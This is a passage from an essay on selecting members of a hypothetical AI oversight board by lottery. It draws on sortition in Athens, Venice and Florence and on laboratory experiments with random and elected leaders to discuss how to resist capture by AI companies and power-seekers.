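A law that disqualifies anyone who volunteers also lets people who don't want to serve escape by claiming to be eager. Suppose half of the 9,500 others do this while all 500 power-seekers keep quiet. The power-seekers' share of the pool would then be 9.5%, instead of the 5% it would be if the law ignored volunteering. Under a compulsory draw, volunteering should neither help nor disqualify anyone. Disqualification makes more sense under a nomination system, where nominees can usually just decline.

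### One term, and no reward afterwards

A power-seeker who gets a seat will probably want to keep it. Letting members serve only once removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointments. The blockchain Algorand takes this idea to an extreme by drawing a new group for each step of its decision process. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* argues that bribers can't target such a group, although they can target representatives who serve fixed terms. An AI board couldn't change its members that often, because new members would need weeks or months to learn the subject.

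A one-term limit could worsen the revolving door, so the board would also need a rule against members later taking jobs at the companies it oversees. A two-year ban would only slightly reduce the value of a promised job, since at 5% interest, $1 million paid two years from now is worth about $907,000 today. The ban helps mainly because a company can't safely put such a promise in writing, so the member has to trust the company to keep it for two years. Members would more easily trust a company already known for hiring former board members.

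The ban would barely affect a nurse or a shop owner, but people who work in AI might have to leave their field. A ban on later posts at any laboratory would have kept Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, off the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public could pay members while the ban lasts. Paying 15 people $150,000 a year for two years would cost $4.5 million, which is small compared with what a laboratory might gain from one favourable vote.

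A further rule could make members wait several years before moving to a more powerful public office. Otherwise an ambitious member might use a dramatic halt to launch a political career. But the government would lose some of the few officials with experience of overseeing AI.

### Conscripts and missing experts

People who never wanted a job may do it badly. A bored member of the example board might skip the briefings or copy another member's vote. Missing meetings is worse, because absences make a halt easier to block, just as empty seats do. The law could fine members for missing meetings, but it can't make them read a 200-page safety report. Paying members might help, as might giving them a short list of clear questions.

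The rule also keeps out people with good reasons to volunteer, such as a researcher who has found a flaw in a company's safety tests. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 eligible people understand how companies train large models, and 40 of them are among the 775 volunteers. These experts, like power-seekers, volunteer at a higher rate than other people, so a draw from the volunteers gives the example board 0.8 experts on average, compared with 0.15 for a draw from everyone.

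One solution is to hear experts as witnesses without giving them a vote. Another is a compulsory qualified lottery, which includes everyone who meets the standard, whether or not they apply. This is closer to Plato's idea of compelling the best-qualified people to serve. The lottery works only if someone can list the qualified people without asking them to come forward.

### Applying the rule to the example board

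No published proposal for an AI governing body seems to bar people for asking to join. *Democratising AI* (2023) comes fairly close in its reasoning, since it offers random selection as an answer to self-selection. One Project's *How to Make AI* compares citizens' assemblies to "voluntary juries". Some AI bodies openly recruit. For example, the page for IAPP's *AI Governance Center Advisory Board* has an "Annual Call for Volunteers", which seems harmless for a board that only gives advice. The arrangements below are illustrations, not anyone's proposal.

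The chair sets the agenda and decides who speaks. Suppose a compulsory draw has filled the 15 seats on the example board from a population in which 5% are power-seekers. If the board asks at its first meeting who would like to be chair, and only power-seekers ever say yes, there is a 54% chance that a power-seeker becomes chair, because that is the chance that the board has at least one (1 − 0.95^15). If the board draws the chair by lot, the chance is 5%. The members could draw a new chair every three months to limit the damage from a bad one. They might prefer a secret ballot without candidates once they know one another well enough to judge who runs a meeting fairly.

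The board's advance rules would cover the emergencies it had foreseen, but someone must be able to respond to others within hours. Each month the board could draw three members at random, any two of whom could pause a training run for up to 72 hours while the full board meets. There is a 5% chance that a single randomly drawn holder is a power-seeker, but only about a 0.7% chance that at least two of three are. Three holders are also easier to reach than one. If each answers the phone 90% of the time, at least two will answer 97% of the time. Two of them still have to agree to a pause, so a company that wants to avoid one might try to frighten or confuse two of the three.

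The rule against seeking office is weakest for the head of staff. The job takes years of experience, and a conscript who hated it could do serious harm, so the board would have to accept people who want it. A few members drawn by lot could search for candidates themselves, including people who had not applied. The person they chose could serve a single five-year term and be barred, with compensation, from working for a laboratory afterward. Eight members could vote to dismiss them at any time. An ambitious candidate could still charm the search panel, and a laboratory may want to capture this post more than any other because the head of staff controls much of what the members read.

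## The historical record in Athens, Venice and Florence

Ancient Athens and the republics of Venice and Florence all used lotteries partly to restrain ambitious men and powerful families. Rich and determined people in these cities spent generations looking for ways around the rules, a test no lottery for an AI body has yet faced.

### Athens

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, the Athenians filled most public offices by lot. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, they drew lots for every routine administrative post except three, among them the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. They elected the holders of those three posts and all military officers.

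The Council of 500 was the largest board of officials that the Athenians drew by lot. Each of the ten tribes into which the city divided its citizens had fifty members on the Council, who served for a year. The Council prepared business for the Assembly, a mass meeting open to all adult male citizens, and carried out the Assembly's decisions. The tribes took turns leading the Council, in an order also set by lot, and the leading tribe drew a new chairman every day.

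Headlam, in *Election by Lot at Athens* (1891), rejected some historians' view that the Athenians filled political offices by lot to learn the will of the gods. Speakers in the law courts used any argument that might move a jury, and the jurors had been picked by lot, but no surviving speech calls the lot sacred.

Headlam thinks Athens used the lottery because it kept officials weak. The Assembly met at least once a month and meant to govern the city directly. A Council of able politicians with their own aims could have made policy while preparing motions, leaving the Assembly only to accept or reject it. The Council's five hundred members, ordinary men chosen by lot for a year, could not do this.

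Athens is therefore an imperfect model for an AI board. The Athenians wanted officials who couldn't defy the Assembly, but the example board would have to defy a rich company without an assembly to support it.

Ambitious Athenians could also gain power without holding any office, by speaking well enough to lead the Assembly. Headlam found no sign that leading politicians needed a seat on the Council. Similarly, someone not chosen in a lottery for an AI board might try to become its favourite adviser.

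#### The allotment machine

The Athenians drew jurors with an allotment machine, the kleroterion, a stone slab with columns of narrow slots. Aristotle describes how they prepared the draw, and surviving pieces of the machines help to explain the rest:

1. Each juror had a ticket marked with one of ten letters. When he arrived at court, he dropped it into his tribe's chest for that letter.
2. A servant shook the chests, and an official drew one ticket from each. Its owner became the ticket-hanger, who put the tickets from that chest into one column of slots. The Athenians drew a new ticket-hanger each time because a permanent one might have tampered with the result.
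3. The official let black and white balls out of a tube one at a time, one ball for each horizontal row of tickets.
4. A white ball gave everyone in the row a place on a jury, and a black ball sent everyone in it home.

According to Taylor's *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (2007), bronze tickets found by archaeologists confirm that the Athenians chose other officials with similar machines.

Because one ball decided a whole row, dishonest ticket-hangers couldn't improve a friend's chance of selection. But they could put several friends in the same row, so that either all of them served or none did.

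#### Volunteers, turns and small pools

Most of these lotteries drew on volunteers. Jurors signed up for the year and then chose which days to attend, and candidates for most offices put themselves forward. The lottery therefore didn't keep out people who wanted a post, but they couldn't count on being chosen.

The Council needed so many people that volunteering probably became more like taking turns. Nobody could serve on it more than twice, so filling its 15,000 places over 30 years took at least 7,500 different men. Headlam looked at surviving lists of members and found two pairs of brothers and a father and son serving together, which he thought could hardly be a coincidence. He suggested that each deme, or local district, might have put forward the men who were next in line.

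A citizen could hold each of the other civil offices filled by lot only once, though he could later hold a different one. This made it hard to build a career in any single office.

Aristotle reports that the demes used to sell the posts they were supposed to fill by lot, so the Athenians moved those draws to the much larger tribes but let the demes keep choosing Council members and dockyard guards. The politician Aeschines later accused his rival Demosthenes of paying men in his own deme not to stand for the Council. Nobody can check the accusation now, but Headlam thought Aeschines was probably just annoyed at Demosthenes' luck.

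Such a bribe would have made sense. If four men enter a draw for one seat, each has a 25% chance. A candidate who pays one rival to withdraw raises his chance to 33%, and one who pays all three guarantees himself the seat without tampering with the draw. Buying out rivals would cost far more in a pool of thousands, which is a good reason not to split an AI board's pool into many small local ones.

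#### Scrutiny before office and audit after it

Every Athenian official, whether chosen by lot or elected, went through a scrutiny called the dokimasia before taking office. Examiners checked that he was a citizen by birth, was old enough and had no debts to the state, but they didn't test his competence. Headlam compares the process to asking a scholarship candidate for a birth certificate.

After oligarchs twice overthrew the democracy in the late fifth century, Athenians also used the scrutiny to keep out men suspected of sympathising with them. Headlam calls this an abuse of a legal check, though he understands why it happened. A rule that lets a screening panel reject "unsuitable" members of an AI board could be abused in the same way, especially if the panel always approves its friends.

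According to Aristotle, the Athenians also drew lots to choose the ten auditors who examined outgoing officials' accounts. Officials who expected to submit their records within a year had good reason to keep them accurate.

The penalties could be severe. Headlam repeats a story from the speechwriter Antiphon about a board of treasurers accused of embezzlement. The Athenians executed all but one of them before they discovered the men were innocent. Fear of a mistaken verdict may have kept some officials honest, but it would also have discouraged sensible people from serving.

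#### The generals, and what changed when Athenians voted

The Athenians didn't trust a lottery to choose their generals, so they elected ten a year and could re-elect them as often as they liked. Headlam was struck by how little political independence the generals gained from this. The Assembly could reverse its policy at any meeting, and if it chose peace, a general who had argued for war had to carry out that decision.

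Taylor tested whether voting and drawing lots produced different kinds of officials. She counted how many known office-holders belonged to demes in or near the city, and compared this with the number to expect if they had matched the citizen population:

| Office | Method | Known office-holders | From in or near the city | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Election | 111 | 41 | 28 |
| Treasurers of the sacred funds | Lot | 250 | 67 | 63 |
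| Council secretaries before 363 BC | Election | 63 | 24 | 16 |
| Council secretaries after 363 BC | Lot | 32 | 5 | 8 |

City men won more elections than chance is likely to explain, but they had no clear advantage in the lotteries. Taylor suggests that voters from nearby demes turned out in greater numbers, and that elections appealed to rich men who liked to compete. About 61% of the elections she could trace went to men rich enough to pay for warships or festivals.

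The secretaries are the best evidence here, because the Athenians kept the office but changed how they filled it. They also lengthened the term from about five weeks to a year and opened the post to citizens outside the Council, so the lottery may not explain the whole difference. Coming from the countryside also didn't make a secretary less ambitious or easier to trust.

#### Whether the lottery reduced corruption

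Headlam thought organised fraud was very difficult in Athens because officials recorded every coin they received and made the records public. They also served for short periods alongside men they might never have met, so they had little time to build the trust that a conspiracy needs. In an election, people who hope to profit from a fraud can help their accomplices win office, but a lottery prevents this.

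He admitted that petty dishonesty was common. But he knew of no case in which large frauds by officials had seriously harmed the city, and he thought the many trials for embezzlement showed that Athenians were watchful. He argued that corruption is worst where convictions are rare. He may be right, but it's hard to say what court record would have changed his mind if many trials are a good sign and few are a bad one.

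Taylor found frequent accusations that men had taken bribes to speak in the Assembly or while serving as ambassadors, but almost no evidence of bribery in elections. She suggests that elections may not have been important enough to manipulate. In one ancient account, a man named Anytos tried to bribe a jury, which was drawn by lot and did have real power.

The low stakes could explain much of Headlam's evidence too. Most officials drawn by lot had little power to sell, like the members of today's advisory citizens' assemblies. Members of the example board would probably face temptations more like an Athenian speaker's than a road commissioner's.

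### Venice

The Venetians used lots to choose the people who would elect their head of state, the doge. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, they followed a ten-round procedure. It began with the members aged 30 or over of the Great Council, the assembly of the nobility. There were about 480 such members in 1268.

| Round | What happened | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lots picked 30 from the Great Council | None |
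| 2 | Lots cut the 30 to 9 | None |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lots cut the 40 to 12 | None |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lots cut the 25 to 9 | None |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lots cut the 45 to 11 | None |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

When Venice elected its Doge, no two members of one family could sit in the same group of electors. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the Venetians designed the procedure to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate and gaining permanent control. They also isolated the electors to make bribery harder.

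Alternating draws with votes made it difficult to arrange bribes in advance, because nobody could predict who would be in the final group of 41. Even if a family got its friends elected to all 40 places in the third round, only 12 of them would survive the next draw, and nobody could know beforehand which 12. Each draw was what Dowlen calls a blind break. The votes in between kept the choice from falling by chance to people whom few others respected.

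The high thresholds also gave minorities some bargaining power. In the third round, a name needed the approval of seven of the nine electors, so any three could block it.

#### The election as a security protocol

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, studied the procedure as computer scientists. Networks of computers sometimes have to elect a leader, and an attacker who has infected some of the machines will try to win that election, much as someone who had corrupted some of the electors in Venice would.

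One model of how Venice elected its doge has two factions whose members never change sides. If a faction can supply enough approvals in a group, it elects as many of its own members as it can to the next group. If neither faction can, they divide the places roughly in proportion to their current strength. The outcome then depends on how many of the nine electors in the third round belong to each faction. A faction with seven or more has effectively won, provided it has enough members to fill the later groups. A faction with three has about a 20% chance of electing its candidate as doge, and one with two or fewer has no chance.

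Their formula gives the following results for a large council. For comparison, the last column shows the chance that a plain draw of 15 people, like the example board, gives the faction a majority.

| Faction's share of all electors | Chance in a simple majority vote | Chance under the Venetian procedure | Chance in a plain draw of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
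| 40% | 0% | 33% | 21% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 95% |

Venice's procedure for electing the doge protects well against a faction that already has a majority. To be 90% sure of choosing the doge, an attacker would have to corrupt about 77% of the electors, instead of just over half in an ordinary vote. But the procedure also gives a faction with 30% of the electors a real chance of winning, while an ordinary vote would give it none.

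An AI company is more likely to have captured a minority of the pool than a majority. If it has captured only a minority, even a plain draw of 15 is safer than the Venetian procedure, which depends heavily on nine people. Designers who want to alternate draws and votes should at least avoid groups that small.

Unlike real Venetians, the voters in the model also never negotiate. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that if a minority had 138 of the 480 nobles, or about 29%, the two sides would more likely than not reach a stage where neither could proceed without the other. A majority might then have to accept a compromise candidate. Either side could have held up the election indefinitely, but no election ever stalled.

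Few of the benefits seem to require all ten rounds. Extra rounds slightly improve a minority's chances, but a version with seven rounds performs almost identically. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the complexity was partly "security theatre", a public show of taking security seriously, though they don't use the term as a criticism. By sitting through a long ritual together, the nobles showed one another that they would accept the winner, at a time when feuds between families were wrecking other Italian cities.

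#### The boy who drew the lots

Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the election was through whoever drew the lots. At first this was a nobleman. From 1328 the Venetians used a boy instead. To choose him, the youngest member of the government's inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica and picked the first boy he saw afterwards. Everyone knew the time and place, so a family could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to stand outside. There's no evidence that anyone did this, but a successful plot would have left little evidence.

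An ambitious man's supporters could also vote tactically in the last round, after the draws were over. In 1423 Francesco Foscari had 17 of the 41 votes on the ninth ballot and 26 on the tenth. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a candidate nobody wanted, to drive other electors towards Foscari, before switching to him themselves. He ruled for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

#### A lottery inside a closed nobility

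In 1297 the Venetians made it much harder for new families to join the Great Council. Of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 procedure, 70 came from families that already had a seat in 1297, although more than a fifth of those families had died out by 1400. Over a third of the doges came from 13 families.

The lottery protected noble families from one another, and ordinary Venetians had no part in it. A draw among senior people in the AI industry might similarly stop one laboratory from dominating the others while they all went on protecting the industry from everyone else.

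The Venetians also made the office of doge less attractive. A doge served for life, but laws restricted what he could do and stopped him from profiting from his position, and he had to pay some state expenses himself.

### Florence

The Florentines drew lots for their highest offices directly. Their government, the Signoria, had nine members who served for only two months. Under rules introduced in 1328, they chose members roughly as follows:

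1. Nominators put forward the names of eligible citizens, mostly members of the city's guilds.
2. A large committee voted in secret on each name. Florentines called this the scrutiny.
3. Officials wrote the names of those who passed on slips and put them in bags.
4. Every two months, somebody drew names from the bags.
5. Officials set a name aside if the man owed taxes, or if he or a close relative had served too recently.

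This is a qualified lottery, like the one Conti and Seele propose for AI ethics boards. The short terms gave many men a turn in office, and participation peaked between 1378 and 1382, when the lesser guilds had a larger share of the places.

#### How the Medici controlled the bags

In 1433 rivals of the banker Cosimo de' Medici had him exiled. A year later, the draw happened to produce a Signoria friendly to him, which called him home. His party then took steps to avoid depending on the luck of the draw again.

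The Medici kept the lottery but controlled it through the accoppiatori, the officials who sorted the slips into the bags. Special councils full of Medici supporters let these officials decide which of the approved names to put in for each draw, a practice Florentines called election "by hand". The accoppiatori therefore made most of the choice before each draw, which still took place every two months.

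Suppose 1,000 people have passed the test for membership of the example board, and 300 of them favour one company. An honest draw from all 1,000 gives that company a majority of the 15 seats about 5% of the time. Now suppose an official puts only 30 names in the bag, and 24 of them favour the company. Only six names belong to anyone else, so the company is certain to get at least nine seats, though an observer who watched only the draw would see nothing wrong.

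Cosimo rarely held high office. He led the Signoria for only three two-month terms, so limits on terms and repeat service hardly affected him. As in Athens, a man could dominate the city without holding the posts filled by lottery.

Events in 1465 suggest that the bags mattered. The Florentines went back to drawing from the full set of approved names, and within months the draw made Niccolò Soderini, an opponent of the Medici, head of the Signoria. He pushed for reforms during his two-month term but achieved little. The following year the Medici defeated their opponents and brought back election by hand. Soderini's selection could have been chance, but the Medici clearly thought an honest lottery was dangerous to them.

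After the Medici lost power in 1494, Florence set up a Great Council modelled on the one in Venice. The Florentines then chose the nominators by lot, which made it harder to control who proposed candidates.

In an AI governing body, the role of the accoppiatori might fall to a small office that checks applicants for conflicts of interest, or to a contractor who cleans up the list before the draw. Few people would notice who held such a job. The safest arrangement is probably to publish the criteria and how many applicants pass, and to let excluded applicants appeal to a different body.

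### What the three cities had in common

None of the three cities relied on a lottery alone. Athens combined lots with legal checks, one-year terms and audits. Florence vetted candidates before and after the draw, and changed its government every two months. Venice gave its electors a single task, isolated them while they did it, and put legal limits on the doge they chose. These other safeguards make it difficult to tell how much the lotteries achieved. A city with the same audits and short terms but with elections instead of lotteries might have done just as well, and there is no such city to compare them with.

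The surviving evidence is also uneven. Much of what historians know about Athenian corruption comes from speeches by men trying to win a case. Inscriptions record the names of some Council members but not why their neighbours did not enter the draw. Failed plots and court cases are easier to find than schemes that succeeded unnoticed, so the absence of a known scandal is only weak evidence of honesty.

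In all three cities, only a minority of people could take part in these lotteries. Athens excluded women, slaves and foreigners, and Headlam thought its democracy depended on slavery because citizens needed free time to govern. Florence excluded most of its workers. Members of such small groups often knew one another and had to live with their reputations after leaving office. A national draw for an AI board would bring together strangers, who might find it harder to conspire but would also be watched by fewer people who knew them.

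The decline of family succession among Venice's doges may owe more to an earlier reform than to the lottery. Before Venice adopted the ten-round election in 1268, seven of its 43 doges came from the previous doge's family, six of them sons who followed their fathers. Under the new procedure, this happened only twice in 75 elections, both times with brothers. But Mowbray and Gollmann point to a reform in the middle of the eleventh century, when the Venetians stopped doges from appointing a co-ruler, who was in effect a chosen heir. In the two centuries between that reform and 1268, no doge came from his predecessor's family.

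## Experiments on random leaders and on people who seek power

Athens, Venice and Florence combined their lotteries with so many other rules that historians can't tell what the lotteries achieved by themselves. In an experiment, researchers can change how a group gets its leader and keep everything else the same. But the leaders are usually students, who hold power for about an hour and can gain only a few dollars by abusing it.

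### Whether a lottery makes leaders less selfish

The experiment that most resembles a qualified lottery took place in Zurich. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, divided 864 students into 144 groups of six. Everyone answered general-knowledge questions, such as naming the capital of Vietnam, and each group then got a leader in one of three ways:

- Competition: the student with the highest score became leader.
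- Lottery: the researchers drew one of the six at random.
- Mixed: the researchers took the three highest scorers and drew one of them at random.

The mixed method copies a rule that the University of Basel introduced in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted the appointment of professors. If more than three candidates qualified, the existing professors split by lot into three groups, each group chose one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw picked one of the three.

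Each leader in Zurich then chose one of four ways to divide some money. Bendahan and colleagues had used the same game in 2015 to study how corruption depends on the amount of power a leader has.

| Option | Leader gets | Each of the 5 followers gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

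A unit was worth about 11 cents. A leader who picked the very selfish option instead of the equal one therefore gained about $18 and cost each follower about $22. Berger and colleagues counted choosing either selfish option as an abuse of power.

The selection method made almost no difference overall. The paper's regression results imply that 15 of the 48 leaders chosen by competition picked a selfish option, compared with 14 of 48 chosen by lottery and 13 of 48 by the mixed method.

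The case for lotteries comes from splitting the leaders by overconfidence. The researchers measured this as the number of questions students thought they had answered correctly minus the number they did answer correctly. The paper gives the first column of results below, and the second follows from the totals.

| Method | Overconfident leaders who were selfish | Other leaders who were selfish |
|---|---|---|
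| Competition | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Lottery | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Mixed | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

Overconfident leaders behaved much better under the mixed method than under competition, as Berger and colleagues had predicted. They argue that winning a contest confirms an overconfident person's belief that he is exceptional, while a random draw reminds him that he was lucky. But the other leaders behaved worse under the mixed method. The theory doesn't explain this, and Berger and colleagues leave it to future research because, by their definition, only overconfident people can show hubris. Someone designing a board can't ignore this result, because a selfish member who was modest about his test score would harm the public just as much.

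The comparison is also weaker because the students estimated their scores after learning whether they were leaders. A student who had just found out that he had the top score in his group had good reason to raise his estimate, so the selection method may have changed who counted as overconfident.

The methods differed more clearly in how able the leaders were. Leaders chosen by competition answered about 7 more questions correctly than their followers, and those chosen by the mixed method about 3.5 more. Compared with competition, the mixed method therefore halved the leaders' advantage in ability but barely reduced their selfishness, at least when all the leaders are counted together.

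A leader's character mattered far more than the selection method. At the start of the session, the students played a trust game. One player could give money to another, the researchers tripled it, and the recipient could either return half of what he then had or keep everything. Players who would have kept everything had about ten times the odds of the others of choosing a selfish option as leader, and a plain lottery does not screen such people out.

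### How well groups perform under random leaders

Psychologists have also claimed that random leaders help groups do better work. The best-known evidence is *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), by Alexander Haslam and colleagues. Groups did a survival task, typically ranking equipment by its usefulness after a crash. Groups with randomly selected leaders did better than groups whose leaders were systematically selected. In a second experiment, groups with random leaders also did better than groups without an appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decisions. A third experiment confirmed that people unaware of these results did not expect them.

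Haslam and colleagues suggest that a leader picked on merit may act superior, which makes the members feel less like a team. That may be true, but they compared random selection with a fairly weak method of picking on merit. According to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, a blog post by a university lecturer, the formally selected leaders were those who did best on a test of leadership qualities. Doing better than that test doesn't show that a lottery would do better than a careful search. The "random" leaders, according to the same post, were chosen by alphabetical order of surname. This probably felt arbitrary enough to keep the leaders humble, but on a real board anyone could predict who would be chosen.

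The student thesis *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* (Marsh, 2008) cites a 2004 study by Henningsen and colleagues as further evidence for this finding.

Elections are a stronger competitor. Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014), in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, put 295 students at Florida State University into 59 groups of five. In each round, every student privately chose an effort level of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Effort cost money, and everyone's bonus depended on whoever in the group had worked least:

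payment = 200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the group)

The researchers first set B at 6. If all five students choose 40, each earns 240, and if all five choose 0, each earns 200. But a student who chooses 10 while another chooses 0 earns only 150. By the sixth round, the lowest effort was 0 in 55 of the 59 groups.

Some groups then got a leader, who could send the others a typed message before each round. Groups elected about half of these leaders, and the researchers picked the rest at random. Some groups also got a larger bonus (B = 10). The table shows the average of the lowest effort in each group over the last six rounds.

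| Bonus | No leader | Random leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays at 6 | 0 | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| B rises to 10 | 5.2 | 30.3 | 38.7 |

Elected leaders outperformed random ones by about 7 units of effort. With only 20 groups of each kind, the difference was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. It reached the 5% level after an adjustment for the leaders' earlier behaviour. Having any leader at all had a much larger and much more certain benefit.

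Voters favoured candidates who had scored well on a trivia quiz, but those candidates were no better at leading. Elected leaders did send more of the messages that helped groups to coordinate. Brandts and colleagues suggest that people who feel they were properly chosen work harder at the job.

Under the proposal to draw the example board's chair by lot, the chair might do the job with less energy, but most of the benefit of having a chair would probably remain. The board could also draw three members at random and let the others elect one of them, which might make the winner feel chosen while preventing most power-seekers from competing. Neither experiment tested that arrangement.

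The Florida game also suited elected leaders because everyone in a group wanted the same outcome and only had to trust the others to aim for it. A board deciding whether to halt a training run must settle real disagreements. Brandts and colleagues mention an experiment by Kocher and others in which elected leaders were more inclined to follow their team's preferences, even against their own. This tendency has both benefits and drawbacks in a chair, who may need to tell 14 colleagues that they have missed something.

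### Whether being elected makes leaders less selfish

Berger and colleagues compared lotteries with a contest of ability, but most political leaders have to win votes. In *Does “being chosen to lead” induce non-selfish behavior* (2019), Drazen and Ozbay tested whether winning a vote changes how leaders behave. They recruited 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, who played 20 rounds in groups of three. Each group had two candidates and one citizen, and each person received a random number from 0 to 100 as their ideal policy. In half of the sessions, the citizen chose which candidate would lead. In the other half, one candidate became leader by lottery, which Drazen and Ozbay call “appointment”.

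The leader then set the policy. Everyone lost 20 cents for each point between the policy and their own ideal. Only one of the 20 rounds, drawn at the end, counted for payment. A completely selfish leader would always choose their own ideal.

Elected leaders picked a different number 39.7% of the time, compared with 25.3% for random leaders. Elected leaders also moved further from their own ideal, by an average of 4.7 points compared with 2.3. Voters knew only the candidates' ideal policies, so they couldn't have picked out the kinder candidates.

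Drazen and Ozbay explain the difference by reciprocity, or returning a favour. When elected leaders gave something up, they helped the citizen who had voted for them more often than they helped the losing candidate. Random leaders showed no clear preference between the two. In their separate experiment with three voters, winners gave more to people who had voted for them than to those who had voted for their opponent or abstained.

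Whether reciprocity is good for an AI board depends on who chooses its members. Gratitude may make elected members serve the public, or at least the part of it that voted for them. If a minister or a company chooses the members, the same gratitude can lead to capture. Members drawn by lot have nobody to thank for their seats, so a lottery removes both effects.

#### The repeat in Valencia

Before the Maryland results appeared in print, an editor of the journal had the experiment repeated with 120 participants at the University of Valencia in Spain. *A Journal-Based Replication of “Being Chosen to Lead”* (Drazen, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result, with random leaders significantly more likely than elected ones to act unselfishly. Leaders of both kinds were also more generous in Valencia than in Maryland.

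Drazen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that both results are noise and the selection method had no systematic effect. The other is culture, since earlier studies had found that Spanish participants return favours differently from participants in other rich countries. Drazen and Ozbay prefer the cultural explanation.

The statistics make noise a more plausible explanation. The Maryland analysis uses 793 decisions, but they came from only 80 candidates in eight sessions. People in the same session influence one another, so treating each decision as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. This question came up during the replication, but the editor left the original analysis unchanged because the reviewers hadn't raised it. Without more replications, it is sensible to assume that electing a board's members has no dependable effect on how selfish they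 are.

Studies of real officials favour elections more clearly, though for different reasons. Drazen and Ozbay cite work by Besley and Coate, who found that household electricity prices are lower in US states that elect their utility regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. The elected regulators' decisions were closer to what voters, rather than the industry, wanted. This looks like good evidence that elections can limit capture, but those regulators wanted to be re-elected, and voters could choose candidates who shared their views. The finding is another form of the accountability objection, and it compares elections with political appointment rather than with a lottery.

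### Whether dishonest people want public office

A rule against seeking office is most useful if the people who seek it are worse than everyone else. Asking people whether they would take bribes doesn't work, so economists have used a game in which players can lie for money and can't be caught.

In the simplest version, a student rolls a die in private, writes down the results and earns more for higher numbers. If she rolls 40 times, an honest total averages 140. If she reports 150, she may have been lucky, since an honest student would do at least that well about 19% of the time. If she reports 180, she has almost certainly lied, because the chance of an honest total that high is roughly 1 in 10,000. The researchers never learn which rolls she lied about, but they can measure cheating quite precisely across a large group by comparing the reported totals with what a fair die would produce.

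Another version asks people to guess each roll in their heads and then say whether they were right. Honest people will be right one time in six. If someone lies about a share c of the rolls that he guessed wrongly, he will claim to be right this often:

1/6 + (5/6) × c

Someone who claims to have guessed 60% of the rolls correctly probably lied about roughly half of his wrong guesses (c = 0.52).

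*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) used a task of this kind with students in India. Students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs, and those who showed more concern for others in a separate measure were less likely to want them. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour at work among civil servants, which is good evidence that the task reflects how people behave outside the experiment.

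Economists in Denmark found the opposite, that honest respondents were more likely to want to work in public service. They used the guessing version and estimated that 14% to 17% of respondents barely cheated, while 17% to 23% cheated practically every time.

The most likely explanation for the difference between India and Denmark is what government jobs offer. A government post is worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one if officials can collect bribes. Where bribes are rare, a dishonest person may do better in business, which leaves the public posts to people who like the work. The two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove this. But if it's right, whether people who seek office are less honest than others depends on how much money a dishonest person could make from the office.

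The UN's scientific panel on AI, which only writes reports, would then attract candidates more like the Danish ones. The example board would probably attract the other kind, because a single vote on a halt could be worth millions to a laboratory. A no-volunteering rule is therefore most valuable for the most powerful bodies. Anything that makes it harder to profit from a seat, such as a ban on later jobs in the industry, should also attract better applicants.

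Tests of competence probably won't keep dishonest people out. Hanna and Wang found that hiring only high-ability applicants would not change the average tendency towards corruption. A qualified lottery with a difficult exam could therefore produce a more expert board that is just as easy to bribe. The dice task wouldn't work as an entrance test either, because anyone who badly wanted the seat would report ordinary numbers.

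These studies are also only indirect evidence about people who seek power, because they measure whether dishonest people are drawn to public employment. A student may want a government job for its security or pension and have no interest in controlling anyone.

A compulsory draw removes self-selection, but it still picks dishonest people in proportion to their share of the population. If 20% of people cheat whenever they safely can, roughly as in the Danish sample, the example board will have three such members on average.

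### What power does to people who did not seek it

Keeping power-seekers out would achieve little if power itself corrupts whoever gets it. The leaders chosen by lottery in Zurich help test this because they had done nothing to get the position. Before the students knew who would lead, each group said how a leader ought to divide the money. All but about five of the 144 groups favoured the equal or the default option, and the leaders heard their own group's answer before they decided. Even so, 29% of the leaders chosen by lottery picked one of the selfish options.

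These results do not show that power corrupted the students. Anyone can say that leaders should be fair without giving anything up, and many of these students were selfish beforehand, since about 46% of all participants would have kept everything in the trust game. To show that power changes people, researchers would have to compare leaders who have more power with similar leaders who have less, but every leader in the main Zurich experiment had the same power.

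In the Maryland experiment, leaders acted more selfishly over time. Those picked at random acted unselfishly in 31% of the first ten rounds and 20% of the last ten. Among elected leaders, the share fell from 45% to 35%. Drazen and colleagues also saw a decline in Valencia, where it was much steeper among elected leaders. Perhaps the leaders got used to putting themselves first. But people also tend to become less generous in repeated games where nobody is in charge, so the change may have little to do with power.

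These results suggest that it is risky to give one randomly chosen person sole control of anything valuable. A board is safer because a majority of its members would have to abuse their position together. But no leader in these experiments was offered a bribe, and bribery could tempt a whole board at once.

### From student games to an AI board

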